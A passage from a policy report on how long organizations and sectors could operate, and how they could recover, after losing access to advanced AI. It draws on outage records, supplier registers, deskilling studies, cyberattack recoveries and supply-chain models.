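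The withdrawal mainly tested whether customers could switch models at short notice. In the housing agency's table, it belongs in the row for the loss of one model, where other AI can do most of the work, not the row for the loss of all advanced AI. A customer who had built software around Fable 5 might have had to change instructions and repeat tests before going back to an older model. That takes work, but it is a different task from finding people to do the job without AI.

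The same order could do much more damage after a year of use. By then, customers might have given the models work that older ones could not do, and reassigned the employees who used to do it. Getting through the June withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how long anyone would last after a later one.

### Which losses remain unobserved

People lost such different things that the lengths of the losses can't be compared directly. The table below gives the longest loss in these cases for each type of component.

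| What people lost | Longest loss | What remains unobserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One or two models | 19 days in 2026 | Losing a model after months of reliance on it |
| One provider's chatbot | About four weeks in 2023, with easy workarounds | Losing a provider for days now that people use AI much more |
| Several providers at once | 34 to 93 minutes of partial disruption in 2026 | A complete loss, or one that lasts a full working day |
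| All language models | Four working days for ten volunteers | A loss that affects a whole organization or sector |

The gaps in sector coverage are just as large. The studies measured output only in share trading and open-source software, and both are unusual. A stock exchange can operate with less trading, and many open-source projects can run late without endangering anyone. None of the studies measured how long a hospital could keep reading scans, a bank checking payments or a benefits office deciding claims after losing AI. They also didn't measure the loss of AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

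This lack of observed failures doesn't show that these sectors have a comfortable margin. Some may hardly depend on AI yet, so they could last a long time without it. Others may have failed in ways that nobody connected with an AI outage. For example, a provider's status page wouldn't show that a patient's diagnosis was delayed because a scan result came a day late.

Further ordinary outages won't settle the question. Suppose a hospital department can last three days without AI and its provider always repairs faults within eight hours. The department will get through every outage, and its record will match that of a department that could last three months. The difference will appear only if a loss lasts more than three days, for instance because of a government order. Long failures of other computer systems offer some evidence about such cases, but none of these AI outages comes close to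 testing them.

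## Estimating how long it takes to restore or replace AI

Almost every loss of AI so far has ended with the same service coming back. An organization that can't count on this has two other routes to recovery: moving the work to another model or to older software, or giving it back to people. Its time to recover is how long the fastest route takes to restore full function. The organization can also combine routes that are too slow or too limited by themselves.

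Suppose the housing agency loses its AI provider and nobody knows when the service will return. Staff can decide 500 cases a day at first and ten more each day after that, so they would reach the full 800 on day 30. A smaller model from another company can handle 180 cases a day, but it won't be ready until day 12. By then staff can decide 620 a day, so staff and the model together reach 800, with 2,880 cases waiting. The agency survives because it has room for 3,000 waiting cases, but with staff alone it would have reached that limit and failed on day 12.7.

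Routes can also interfere with each other. If the agency's most experienced people have to take time from training colleagues to test the new model, staff capacity might grow by eight cases a day instead of ten. The backlog would then reach 3,000 a few hours before the model was ready.

Extra routes protect against a very long recovery only if they don't share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the provider is still down after a month and a 40% chance that the agency is still unable to switch. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 12%. If a single event, such as a government order that covers every advanced model, could block both routes, the chance could be as high as 30%.

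### Restoring the same service

The likely repair time depends on why the service stopped, so it makes sense to estimate it separately for each cause. For technical faults, the provider's incident records are the best evidence. An average would be too optimistic for planning because a few incidents last much longer than the rest. Providers also have the same reason as Ford's suppliers to promise a quick recovery.

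Incident records are of little use for estimating recovery time if a government has ordered the service to stop. When Anthropic withdrew models in June 2026, engineers could have restored them at any time, but the company had to wait for permission. If a provider goes bankrupt or retires a model for good, the service may never return, and the agency needs one of the other routes to recovery.

### Switching to another model or older software

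Switching involves at least five steps. The times below are invented. An unprepared agency starts looking for a new provider after the loss, while a prepared one already has a contract and has recently tested the replacement.

| Step | What has to happen | Unprepared | Prepared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Sign a contract, check security and privacy, open accounts | 10 days | None |
| Computing capacity | Get enough capacity for the full workload | 15 days | 2 days |
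| Integration | Connect the model to case files and rewrite its instructions | 8 days | 1 day |
| Re-testing | Run old cases through the model and check its answers | 7 days | 1 day |
| Approval | Get the responsible manager or regulator to accept the results | 5 days | 1 day |

The prepared agency needs three days. The unprepared agency needs 30 days rather than 45 because it can integrate the model and test it on a few cases while it waits for capacity. If capacity took 40 days to arrive instead of 15, the unprepared agency would need 55 days, and faster testing would not reduce that.

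Measured times for the whole sequence with AI are hard to find, but one bank's change of software shows how badly a switch can go even with years to prepare. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform began failing immediately, and many customers could not use their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December, according to the UK regulators that later fined it. An investigation by the law firm Slaughter and May found that the technology supplier had run some of its most important tests on only one of the two new data centers. An organization that has just lost its AI would be under even more pressure to cut testing short.

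Capacity is the step that a single organization can do least about. Suppose a provider that does 40% of all AI work fails. Its rivals do the other 60% and are running at 80% of their capacity, so at full capacity they could do 75%. They can therefore absorb 15 of the 40 displaced percentage points, or three-eighths. If they then add 5% of their original capacity each month, it will take almost seven months to absorb the rest.

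A test on a normal day wouldn't reveal this problem, because there would be plenty of spare capacity for one customer switching alone. AI companies use many of their chips to train new models, and could presumably switch some of these to serving customers in an emergency. But an agency without a reservation might still have to wait behind existing customers. A contract that reserves capacity would help, provided the new company hasn't promised the same chips to several customers.

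Older software avoids this competition if it runs on the agency's own computers. Restoring it could still take a long time if the agency has let the license lapse or changed the format of its case files. If the software handled only the simplest cases, it can shorten the recovery but not complete it.

### What supplier registers record

Financial regulators have begun to collect information about how easily firms could replace their suppliers. From March 18, 2027, many British financial firms must notify regulators before entering an important supplier arrangement and submit a register of these arrangements each year. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) designed the reporting template with the Bank of England and its bank supervision arm, and the Bank of England's *PS7/26* contains the matching policy. The FCA's guidance lists "Artificial intelligence & machine learning" as an example of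 a service type, and says AI models used for trading will normally be important enough to report.

The EU has a similar register of financial firms' technology suppliers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The instructions are on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Question | UK template | EU register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the firm replace the supplier? | A rating by the firm's own method | Four levels, from "not substitutable" to "easily substitutable" |
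| Can it bring the work back in-house? | A rating by the firm's own method | Easy, difficult or highly complex |
| Has it identified another supplier? | No such field | Yes, no or not assessed |
| What time limit or target applies? | Impact tolerance in hours | Recovery time objective in hours |
| How long would replacement take? | No such field | No such field |

Both registers therefore record roughly how hard a supplier would be to replace, but not how many days it would take. This omission is strange in the British template because the FCA's guidance already tells firms to consider the "timeframe" of replacing a supplier, in normal and stressed conditions, when they decide whether an arrangement is important enough to report. Regulators could ask for that figure and the date the firm last tested it. Firms would probably object, since the FCA has just cut the number of fields by 20% after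 complaints that there were too many.

The ratings are also hard to compare because EU firms write their own definitions of levels such as "highly complex". One bank might use that level for a three-month move and another for a two-year one. The column for recovery targets is in hours, but a firm without a target has to enter zero, so averaging the column without removing the zeros makes the targets look shorter than they are.

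Readers can still use the existing fields to spot an implausible plan. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* warns about plans that name an alternative supplier when no contract is close to signature and getting started would take longer than the notice period. If a provider can leave with 30 days' notice and its replacement needs 90 days to start, the firm will have no provider for 60 days. The British template includes notice periods in days, but they apply to an orderly end of the contract. If the provider is lost suddenly, the gap could be the full 90 days.

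Both registers also number the links in the supply chain, starting with direct suppliers and then their subcontractors. This could reveal that a bank's main AI provider and its backup depend on the same cloud. But firms told the FCA that they struggle to get information about companies they have no contract with. Matt Saunders of the consultancy Adaptavist similarly told The Stack, a technology news site, that the register requires a view of the supply chain that many firms "frankly don't yet have".

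### Giving the work back to people

People who once did the work may need only a refresher and a current license, while newcomers need the full training. In the UK, becoming a consultant radiologist usually takes about 12 years: five at medical school, two of general hospital work and five of specialist training. A nursing degree takes three years. In the United States, a new air traffic controller typically needs two to three years to qualify fully.

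Governments can shorten some of this time in an emergency. In March 2020, Britain's medical regulator gave temporary registration to thousands of doctors who had recently left the profession. It could do this in days because the doctors already had the skills and needed only to be registered.

The time to recover can therefore jump when too few former workers remain. Suppose a hospital that lost AI would need ten extra radiologists, and 20 former ones would be willing to come back. If a tenth of those remaining become unavailable each year, about 11 are left after six years, and the hospital could recover within weeks. After seven years fewer than ten are left, so the hospital must train someone from scratch or recruit from other hospitals, which may have lost the same AI.

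Newcomers also need experienced staff to train them. Suppose each experienced caseworker can train two others in three months, and the new caseworkers can then teach too. Ten caseworkers would become 30 in three months and 90 in six, but one caseworker would need a year to build a team of 81. In this example, losing nine-tenths of the experienced staff doubles the training time. The delay would be longer if teaching left caseworkers less time to decide cases.

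Some work done with AI has no former workers to call back. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations achieved verified success 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%. An accountant who builds a program this way may never have written code by hand. If the accountant's department comes to rely on the program and then loses AI, it will have to hire a programmer who has never seen the program.

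Professional programmers may have trouble too. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. They were still practicing how to plan software but getting less practice at writing it, and they would have to do both after losing AI.

### Whether experienced doctors lose their skill

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before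 and 22.4% after.

If the fall was real, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients. They could still do just as many colonoscopies, so a test that counted only completed procedures would show no loss of fallback capacity.

It is less clear that AI caused the fall. AI was not assigned at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so a heavier workload could have caused the fall.

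A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
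| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but neither group did significantly better or worse after the trial withdrew the AI than before they had it. That withdrawal makes the trial more like a loss of AI than the Polish study is. But most doctors had done only about 100 colonoscopies with AI, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer after losing it.

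The two results may be more compatible than they seem. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to what the Polish study found. A hospital could reasonably assume that experienced doctors keep most of their skill after a few months with AI, but neither study supports an estimate of how much they keep after five years.

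### Whether new programmers acquire the skill

Studies of programmers mostly test whether people learn a skill while using AI, rather than whether they lose one they already had, so the results are better evidence about newcomers than about former workers.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior engineers two tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library. Some had an AI assistant and others did not. On a quiz afterward, those with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap in debugging (InfoQ, 2026). Debugging is probably the skill a team would need most after losing the AI that wrote its code.

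The engineers' results seem to depend on how they used AI. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, the four who delegated most averaged below 40%, while five who asked for explanations averaged above 65%. These groups are very small, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. Anthropic, where the research took place, also links better results to using AI to build understanding.

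*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students and found a larger gap in memory. Students with AI scored an average of 0.89 out of 1 on the programming task, compared with 0.69 for those without it. Two days later, the AI group scored lower on a test of what they remembered, at 0.39 compared with 0.52. By then, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of the others.

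A manager who judged these students by their AI-assisted work would choose the wrong group to take over if AI were lost. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found the same problem with logic puzzles. Participants who had asked AI for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted performance overestimated how well they would do without it.

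*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) provides some evidence over a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, stronger traces were associated with slightly slower improvement, by about 6% of the average gain in rating. There was no clear link among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI, though people who learn well with AI may be the ones who qualify.

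Other experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated participants who had used AI did modestly better on a later exercise without it, and more educated participants did about the same as those who had never had it. Yao also describes a call center where workers still handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before getting it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

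Experience may explain some of the disagreement. Yao summarizes a three-month trial with patent lawyers, which the newsletter The Signal says included 133 lawyers in 11 firms. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it during the trial outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. The senior lawyers already knew how to draft a patent, so they could probably judge which of the AI's suggestions were worth learning from.

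*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these do not establish a durable loss of skill. Even so, they give employers a reason to count two groups of staff separately. Staff who did the work before AI arrived can probably still serve as a fallback, at least for a while. Employers should count those who have always done it with AI only after they have shown that they can do it without.

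Software engineers' expectations of themselves are harder to interpret. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, asked a non-representative sample of 119 software practitioners to imagine arriving at work one day without their AI tools. Forty-five described slower or harder work, and 35 expected little or no effect. Nineteen gave answers that the researchers classed as overreliance, and some of these said they would postpone work until the tools came back.

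One participant expected little effect and wrote, "I would wait until the LLM was available again." Waiting is sensible for a day, but if the loss lasts a month, it means doing none of the work that used to involve AI.

### Long failures of other digital systems

No large organization has yet had to work for months without AI after losing it. Cyberattacks have forced large organizations to work that long without ordinary computer systems, and three of these attacks illustrate time to survive and time to recover in a long failure.

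On May 14, 2021, criminals encrypted much of the network of Ireland's public health service, which then shut down all of its systems. Staff went back to pen and paper. Emergency departments stayed open, but the Rotunda, a Dublin maternity hospital, cancelled most outpatient visits the same day. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week. According to PwC's review for the health service, decrypting every server and restoring 1,075 of 1,087 applications still took until September 21, 130 days after the attack.

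Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, passes insurance claims and payments between American healthcare providers and insurers. It disconnected its systems after a cyberattack on February 21, 2024. Pharmacies immediately had trouble checking patients' insurance, and military pharmacies began filling prescriptions by hand, starting with urgent ones. Pharmacy services were largely back after 15 days, but the company took about nine months to fully restore its claims clearinghouse. In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 60% of hospitals expected to need between two weeks and three months to return to normal after the company's systems had fully recovered.

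The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. It could not run its factories by hand, so production stopped at once. The first plants restarted on October 8, and output returned to normal around mid-November. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations.

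| Organization | What failed first | How people coped | First major recovery | Full or nearly full function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irish health service | Outpatient visits, on the first day | Paper records and postponed care | Gradual, over several weeks | 130 days |
| Change Healthcare | Pharmacy insurance checks, on the first day | Manual prescriptions, other claims companies and loans | 15 days | About nine months |
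| Jaguar Land Rover | Car production, on the first day | Almost no manual production | About five weeks | About 11 weeks |

In all three cases something failed on the first day, so the time to survive depends on which services count as the minimum. If the minimum for Irish hospitals was emergency care, working on paper was enough until the computers came back. If it included routine outpatient visits, the time to survive was close to zero. The Irish case doesn't show how long hospitals could have worked on paper alone, because they got some of their systems back along the way.

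The gap between first and full recovery matters as much. A single time to recover for all of Change Healthcare would have misled customers who relied on different services. A pharmacy needed a buffer for about two weeks, not the nine months that full recovery took, while a hospital that relied on the company's clearinghouse might have needed enough cash to last much longer.

Outside money also enlarged the buffers. UnitedHealth lent healthcare providers more than $8 billion, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover. Loans can keep a clinic or a parts supplier in business while it waits, but they don't get scans read or housing applications decided.

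Restoring AI could be faster than these recoveries if the provider still has a clean copy of the model and enough chips to run it. Replacing it with manual work is likely to be slower, because in these cases nobody had to train a new workforce before work could continue. The staff had lost their records and connections, but Irish doctors and nurses still knew how to examine a patient and write up the findings by hand, and American pharmacists still knew how to fill a prescription.

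## When several sectors lose AI at once

In all three cyberattacks, the victims could get help from parts of the economy that still worked. Change Healthcare's customers could move to other claims companies, and Jaguar Land Rover could borrow money. A loss of all advanced AI would also disrupt claims companies and banks. Estimates for a single sector leave this out because they are based on every other sector working as usual.

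### A recovery that has to wait

Suppose sector A processes payments, sector B runs the phone and data networks, and both lose AI on the same day. Studied alone, A survives for 10 days and recovers in 8, so it has 2 days of slack, while B survives for 5 days and recovers in 12. These figures are invented.

A's engineers need B's networks to install and test a replacement for the AI. They work for five days, stop when B fails, and start again when B returns on day 12. They still have three days of work left, so A's recovery takes 15 days instead of eight. A fails on day 10, before the replacement is ready.

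The average slack of the two sectors is minus 2.5 days, which doesn't show whether A will fail. Adding a third sector with 20 days of slack would raise the average to five days without helping either of the others. The shortest time to survive is more useful because it gives the date of the first failure, but it doesn't show which sectors will fail next.

To find A's real recovery time R, we count only the time when B is working:

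∫₀ᴿ b(t) dt = 8,

where b(t) is 1 while B works and 0 while it is down. If A needed several other sectors, b(t) would be 1 only while all of them worked.

| Change | A recovers on | Outcome for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Day 15 | Fails on day 10 |
| A can survive five days longer | Day 15 | Just survives |
| B returns on day 7 instead of day 12 | Day 10 | Just survives |
| B can survive three days longer | Day 8 | Survives with two days to spare |

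A regulator responsible only for payments would probably ask A for five more days of buffer. Adding three days of buffer at B would protect A better, even though B would still fail.

B's failure could also shorten A's time to survive. Suppose four days of A's work can wait and its staff can do 60% of the work without AI, which gives the 10 days. If they can do only 20% once the networks are down, A fails after 7.5 days. Shared fallbacks can shorten A's time even before B fails, because two plans that are each accurate alone can't both work if they rely on the same people. If 20 percentage points of A's 60% come from temporary workers whom B also plans to hire, and each sector gets half of them, A can do only 50% of its work and lasts eight days.

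### Following a shortage through the economy

With dozens of sectors, these calculations need a computer. Economists who study disasters use *input-output models*, which record how much each industry buys from each of the others. Stéphane Hallegatte's version adds inventories. As the OECD describes it, each industry takes its inputs from an inventory and places orders to refill it, so a shortage reaches the next industry only after a delay.

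Pichler and colleagues built on Hallegatte's work for *In and out of lockdown*, their model of the British economy during COVID-19. Each simulated day has four main steps:

1. Industries order the inputs they need, plus some extra if their stocks are below target.
2. Each industry produces as much as its workers, its scarcest critical input and its customers' orders allow, whichever is least.
3. An industry that cannot fill every order gives each customer the same share of what it asked for.
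4. Industries add the deliveries to their stocks and subtract what they used.

Suppose trucking companies lose AI and can make only 60% of their deliveries. Pharmacies use no AI and hold a 10-day stock of medicines. Each day they sell a day's worth and receive 0.6 of a day's worth, so their stock runs out after 25 days. A survey that asked pharmacies about their own use of AI would not have revealed this risk.

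The third step matters here because a hospital and a garden center would each get 60% of their deliveries. Hospitals and pharmacies could last much longer with the same number of trucks if the trucking companies served them first.

*Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity*, which applies Hallegatte's model to Hurricane Katrina, distinguishes three kinds of supplies. Shortages of essential supplies that nobody can store, such as electricity and water, can paralyze the economy. Shortages of essential supplies that firms can store, such as steel, cause trouble later, and shortages of nonessential supplies matter only in the long run. AI resembles electricity in that users can't store much of it, but people can do some of its work. *Climate stress test of the global supply chain network* found that when companies hold little inventory, flood damage spreads faster, causes larger losses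 and leaves fewer companies able to recover. Services that can postpone little of their work would probably be vulnerable in the same way.

*Economic impacts of a drastic gas supply shock and short-term mitigation strategies* (2024) adapts Pichler and colleagues' model to a case closer to the loss of AI, in which many Austrian industries lose Russian gas at once. To adapt the model to AI, researchers would replace each industry's gas use with its AI use and add the share of work that people could still do without it.

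The results would depend heavily on which industries modelers treated as unable to work without AI, just as Pichler and colleagues' results depended on which inputs they treated as critical. Demand and stocks of inputs would matter too. In *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), the first version of their paper, a lockdown that reduced only supply left the information technology industry short of electronics, so it cut its output after 11 simulated days. The industry did better when demand fell as well.

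That first version, published in May, predicted that British output would fall by 21.5% in the second quarter of 2020. The official estimate of the actual fall was 22.1%, while the median forecast from other institutions was 16.6%. The first version's predictions for individual industries were much less accurate, with an average error of 14 percentage points. A government planning for a loss of AI would care most about individual industries, since a small fall in total output could include a complete failure of payments.

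### Backups that share a supplier

*Structural Measures of Resilience for Supply Chains* defines resilience as the highest supplier failure rate at which a chosen share of products, such as 90%, is almost certain to survive. Each product has several possible suppliers, and production stops if all of them fail or if any required input is missing.

If each supplier has a 10% chance of failing, a product with three independent suppliers of the same input has a 0.1% chance of losing all three. But a product that needs ten different inputs, each with a 1% chance of being unavailable, has a 9.6% chance of missing at least one. The risk therefore falls with more suppliers of the same input and rises with more kinds of input. The paper's example is a 2012 explosion at a German plant that made a chemical for nylon fuel lines. The chemical was effectively available from only one source, and its loss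 affected eight of the 11 products in the network.

Having several suppliers gives less protection with AI than it normally does, because many sectors rent AI from the same few providers, and those providers may rent computers from the same cloud companies. If a bank's three AI providers all use one cloud that has a 5% chance of failing, the bank has at least a 5% chance of losing all three, which is 50 times the figure for independent suppliers. In simulations of three small supply networks, the benefit of having ten suppliers per product disappeared as the suppliers' failures became perfectly correlated.

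The overlapping outages of September 3, 2026, showed that several AI providers can have trouble on the same morning, whatever the cause. A provider that is still working normally may lack the capacity to take on the others' customers.

This approach helps to identify fragile arrangements, but it can't produce a time to survive because it doesn't model how long events take. It represents inventory only as a lower chance that a missing input will stop production. A failure that spreads in an hour looks the same as one that takes a month.

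### Preparing for failures that come together

Ford's model usually removed one supplier at a time. Gao, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2019), in *Disruption risk mitigation in supply chains*, extend it to several failures at once, when planners know only roughly how likely these are. Their method decides where to hold stock:

1. Planners enter each supplier's recovery time, its chance of disruption, and how strongly its disruptions are correlated with those of other suppliers.
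2. For any combination of failures, a linear program much like Ford's finds the smallest possible loss, given where the stock is.
3. The method considers every probability distribution that fits the figures from the first step. It picks the one with the highest average loss in the worst cases, for instance the worst 10%.
4. It then places the stock, within a fixed budget, so that this average is as low as possible.

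The third step is necessary because correlations between pairs don't determine how often larger groups fail together. Suppose three sectors each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and each pair has a 2% chance of failing together. All three might fail together in 2% of years, or never. If losing one sector costs nothing, losing two costs $1 billion and losing all three costs $10 billion, the average loss in the worst 5% of years is $4 billion in the first case and $1 billion in the second. Planners using Gao and colleagues' method would prepare for the $4 billion loss.

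To handle uncertain recovery times, the method replaces a supplier with a chain of copies, one for each possible time, and exactly one copy fails. One of the copies has a recovery time of zero, which represents no disruption. This could capture the problem with sector A: one copy of A would recover in eight days and another in 15, and the 15-day copy would fail when B does. But someone must first notice that A's recovery depends on B, because otherwise the method takes A's recovery time as given whatever happens to B.

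Gao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network with nine suppliers, based on a case study of an internet company. They compared it with a plan that had the same stock budget and guarded against any single failure. With their method, the network lost 41% to 44% fewer sales on average, and 29% to 33% fewer in the worst 10% of cases. But the test made multiple failures unusually common. On average, one supplier was down in each scenario, far more than in reality, and two pairs of suppliers nearly always failed together.

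Faster recovery helped least at three of the four suppliers with the longest recovery times, though extra capacity at those three helped a lot. A government that focused only on speeding up recovery in the slowest sector could likewise waste its effort.

The method still relies on suppliers' own recovery times and leaves out shipping delays. Standard software could not solve it for large networks, so it may suit a dozen vital services better than a whole economy.

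### When AI is needed to restore AI

In the two-sector example, A waited for B but B did not wait for A. Now suppose that a cloud company relies on AI to find and repair faults, and that the AI runs on the company's own cloud. The AI would be back two days after the cloud, and the cloud would be back three days after the AI. Writing R for each time to recover,

R(AI) = R(cloud) + 2 and R(cloud) = R(AI) + 3.

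Together these give R(AI) = R(AI) + 5, which no number satisfies, so the time to recover is undefined. Neither service comes back unless someone breaks the loop. Reading the plans separately would not reveal the problem, since one gives a recovery time of two days and the other three. To find such loops, planners can draw an arrow from each service to everything it needs to recover. If the arrows form a loop, at least one service in it must be able to restart without the others.

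In practice, people can usually do some of the repairs themselves. Let x be the share of AI capacity that is running, m the share that people restore each day without AI, and r the share that fully working AI could restore in a day. If AI that is only partly restored helps in proportion, then

dx/dt = m + rx,

and full recovery takes ln(1 + r/m)/r days. The table uses r = 50% a day. The last column assumes that AI is no help until 20% of it is running.

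| Restored by people each day | AI helps from the start | AI helps only after 20% is running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.8 days | 6.6 days |
| 1% | 7.9 days | 23 days |
| 0.1% | 12.4 days | 203 days |
| None | Never | Never |

Even a very small team can start the recovery if a little AI is useful immediately, but the same team needs months if AI is useful only once a large part of it is running. A company could find out which case applies by testing the smallest set of machines and software that can do useful repair work.

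A similar loop has already occurred without AI. On October 4, 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centers from the internet. The failure also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers would normally use to fix it. The company had to send people to the data centers, where security measures slowed them down. Facebook's services were offline for about six hours.

The closest tested analogue is the restart of a dead power grid. Most large power stations need electricity for pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Grid operators therefore pay some stations to be ready for a *black start*, a start without outside power, for example with a hydroelectric turbine or a diesel generator. These stations power a few lines and start other stations, and engineers gradually join the powered areas. The engineers need to talk to each other during the blackout, so their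 communications equipment has its own backup power.

After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, engineers used hydroelectric stations and connections to neighboring countries to restart the grid. Spain's transmission network was working again about 16 hours after the failure. Britain has set a required time to recover. By the end of 2026, its grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days.

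An AI equivalent of a black-start station might be a small model on independent computers, with its software, passwords and instructions stored offline. Staff would have to practice starting it without help from any other AI. The comparison with the grid is somewhat optimistic, because Spain and Portugal could draw power from neighbors whose grids were running, while a loss of all advanced AI would leave no advanced system to help with recovery.

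### From resilient banks to a resilient financial system

British financial regulators have gone further than most in looking beyond single firms. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) describes how its Financial Policy Committee approaches risks to the financial system as a whole. The committee considers resilient firms essential but possibly not sufficient, because regulators would miss some risks if they only added up those of individual firms. For instance, many firms may use the same software or AI models, or rely on the same emergency resources.

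*Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024) adds that a firm can harm others by protecting itself. A bank that suspects a payment system is under attack may disconnect to keep its own data safe, which leaves its customers and other banks unable to complete payments.

The committee has therefore set an impact tolerance for the whole financial system, in addition to those that regulators require firms to set for themselves. The system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even after a severe disruption. The Bank tests this with simulated cyberattacks. After a 2022 exercise involving corrupted payment data, the committee accepted that rushing to meet the deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it. The exercise also showed that firms need to check how much work their fallback systems can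 handle.

Real failures also provide some evidence. Britain's central payment system, which settles more than £700 billion on an average day, was disrupted for six hours on August 14, 2023. On July 18, 2024, a fault at the messaging service Swift stopped high-value payments for four hours. Adeney and colleagues report that all payments were settled by the end of the day in both cases. These observations are censored, so they show only that the whole system can cope with a disruption of several hours.

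The Bank's approach also covers suppliers. A 2023 law lets the British Treasury designate outside companies as critical to the financial sector, and regulators can then set standards for those companies' services. This could reveal that many banks depend on the same cloud or AI provider, which no bank could see from its own records.

The approach still leaves out much of what a joint loss of AI would involve. In 2024 payments were the only service with a system-wide tolerance, although the committee was considering others. Its stress tests had concentrated on cyberattacks. An end-of-day deadline also doesn't measure how long banks could keep meeting it without AI. The committee recognizes that finance depends on electricity and communications, but its tolerance doesn't cover those sectors. In the two-sector example, a financial regulator would need to know that the networks would be down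 from day 5 to day 12, and only the telecommunications companies or their regulator could estimate that.

Loss of confidence is even harder to include, and calculations based on backlogs ignore it. The Bank of England considers it the most likely way for an operational failure to destabilize the financial system, because manual work can often replace a broken computer system but trust is difficult to restore. A bank might have enough staff to process payments for ten days without AI, but if customers start withdrawing their savings on the second day, it could fail long before the ten days are up.

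## Tracking the margin from year to year

An estimate of the margin goes out of date as organizations change how they use AI and whom they employ. If regulators repeated the estimate every year, they could see whether the margin was shrinking. Ordinary statistics are unlikely to show this, because they describe services while their AI is working.

Suppose the housing agency repeats its estimate every year for three years. In all three years, it has to decide 800 cases a day, and up to 3,000 can wait. If it lost AI, it could train or hire enough people to decide ten more cases each day than the day before. But its experienced staff are leaving, so each year it could decide fewer cases on the first day without AI.

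| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases decided per day with AI | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Cases staff could decide per day without AI | 500 | 350 | 200 |
| Time to survive if no capacity returns | 10 days | 6.7 days | 5 days |
| Time to recover | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days |
| Slack | −20 days | −38 days | −55 days |
| Required buffer | 4,500 cases | 10,125 cases | 18,000 cases |
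| Share of the required buffer the agency has | 67% | 30% | 17% |

Daily output never changes, and productivity figures would improve. If each caseworker can decide ten cases a day without AI, the agency has gone from 50 caseworkers to 35 and then 20, so output per caseworker has risen from 16 cases a day to 40. Staffing records would show that people had left, but they would show no change if the agency had kept all 50 caseworkers and they had gradually forgotten how to do the work.

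Time to survive falls each year, but it understates how much the margin shrinks. It drops by 3.3 days in the second year and only 1.7 in the third, so someone who tracked only this figure might think the problem was levelling off. Over the same two years, the required buffer grows by 5,625 cases and then by 7,875. Between the first year and the third, time to survive halves while the required buffer quadruples. The agency's shortfall, the number of cases it needs room for beyond what it has, grows from 1,500 to 15,000.

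### What to record for each sector

A regulator could build the indicator from five series for each essential sector. None of them exists yet in the form it would need.

| Series | What to record | What exists as of December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback capacity | Share of the minimum service that people and older software can provide, and the date of the last test | No regular series, only one-off studies and a survey question about jobs |
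| Buffer | Days of work that can safely wait | Impact tolerances that British financial firms set for themselves |
| Switching time | Days a firm took to move its work to another provider in a test | Ratings of difficulty in financial supplier registers, with no number of days |
| Independent providers | Number of usable providers that don't share a cloud or an underlying model | Partial supply chains in the same registers, and counts of coding tools on GitHub |
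| Share of work done by AI | Share of completed work, weighted by importance | Fairly good data for open-source software; elsewhere, mostly counts of firms that use AI |

The date of the last test should appear with the fallback figure because an untested estimate gets less reliable as people leave or lose practice. A regulator could lower the bottom of the published range for each year without a test. A firm that disliked the lower figure could then raise it by running a test.

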